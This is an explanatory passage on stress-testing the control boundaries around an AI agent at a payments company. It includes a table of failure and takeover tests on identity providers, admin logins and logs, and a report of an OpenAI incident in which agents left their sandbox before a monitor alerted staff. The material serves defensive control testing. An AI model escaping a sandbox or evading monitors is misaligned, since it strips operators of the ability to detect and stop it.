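The payments company could do this on a copy of its system, with a test account at the bank. Before each test, staff would write down which boundaries they expect to survive, since a wrong prediction suggests that the map is missing a dependency.

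| What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Shut down the identity provider | Whether anyone can still stop the agent |
| Take control of both administrators' logins | Whether anything outside the identity provider delays or reveals a bad policy change |
| Take control of the host | Whether payments, credentials and new log entries all fail together |
| Cut the connection to the log | Whether payments continue without a record |
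| Enter a false account number for a supplier | Whether any check uses a source other than the supplier record |

Shutting down a component tests something different from taking it over. An identity provider that goes offline is easy to notice, but a compromised one keeps confirming logins, including some false ones. A company that rehearses only outages will learn how well its boundaries work during accidents, but little about whether they would stop an intruder.

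According to The National Law Review, the US guidance recommends that after an incident, an operator check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting its agents. It also suggests replaying the recorded incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the July activity, and Business Today reports that an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

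A replay keeps the agents' actions fixed, but live agents facing the same monitor might have acted differently. OpenAI could test this by giving new agents control of a service that the sandbox and the monitor share, and counting how often the alert still arrives.
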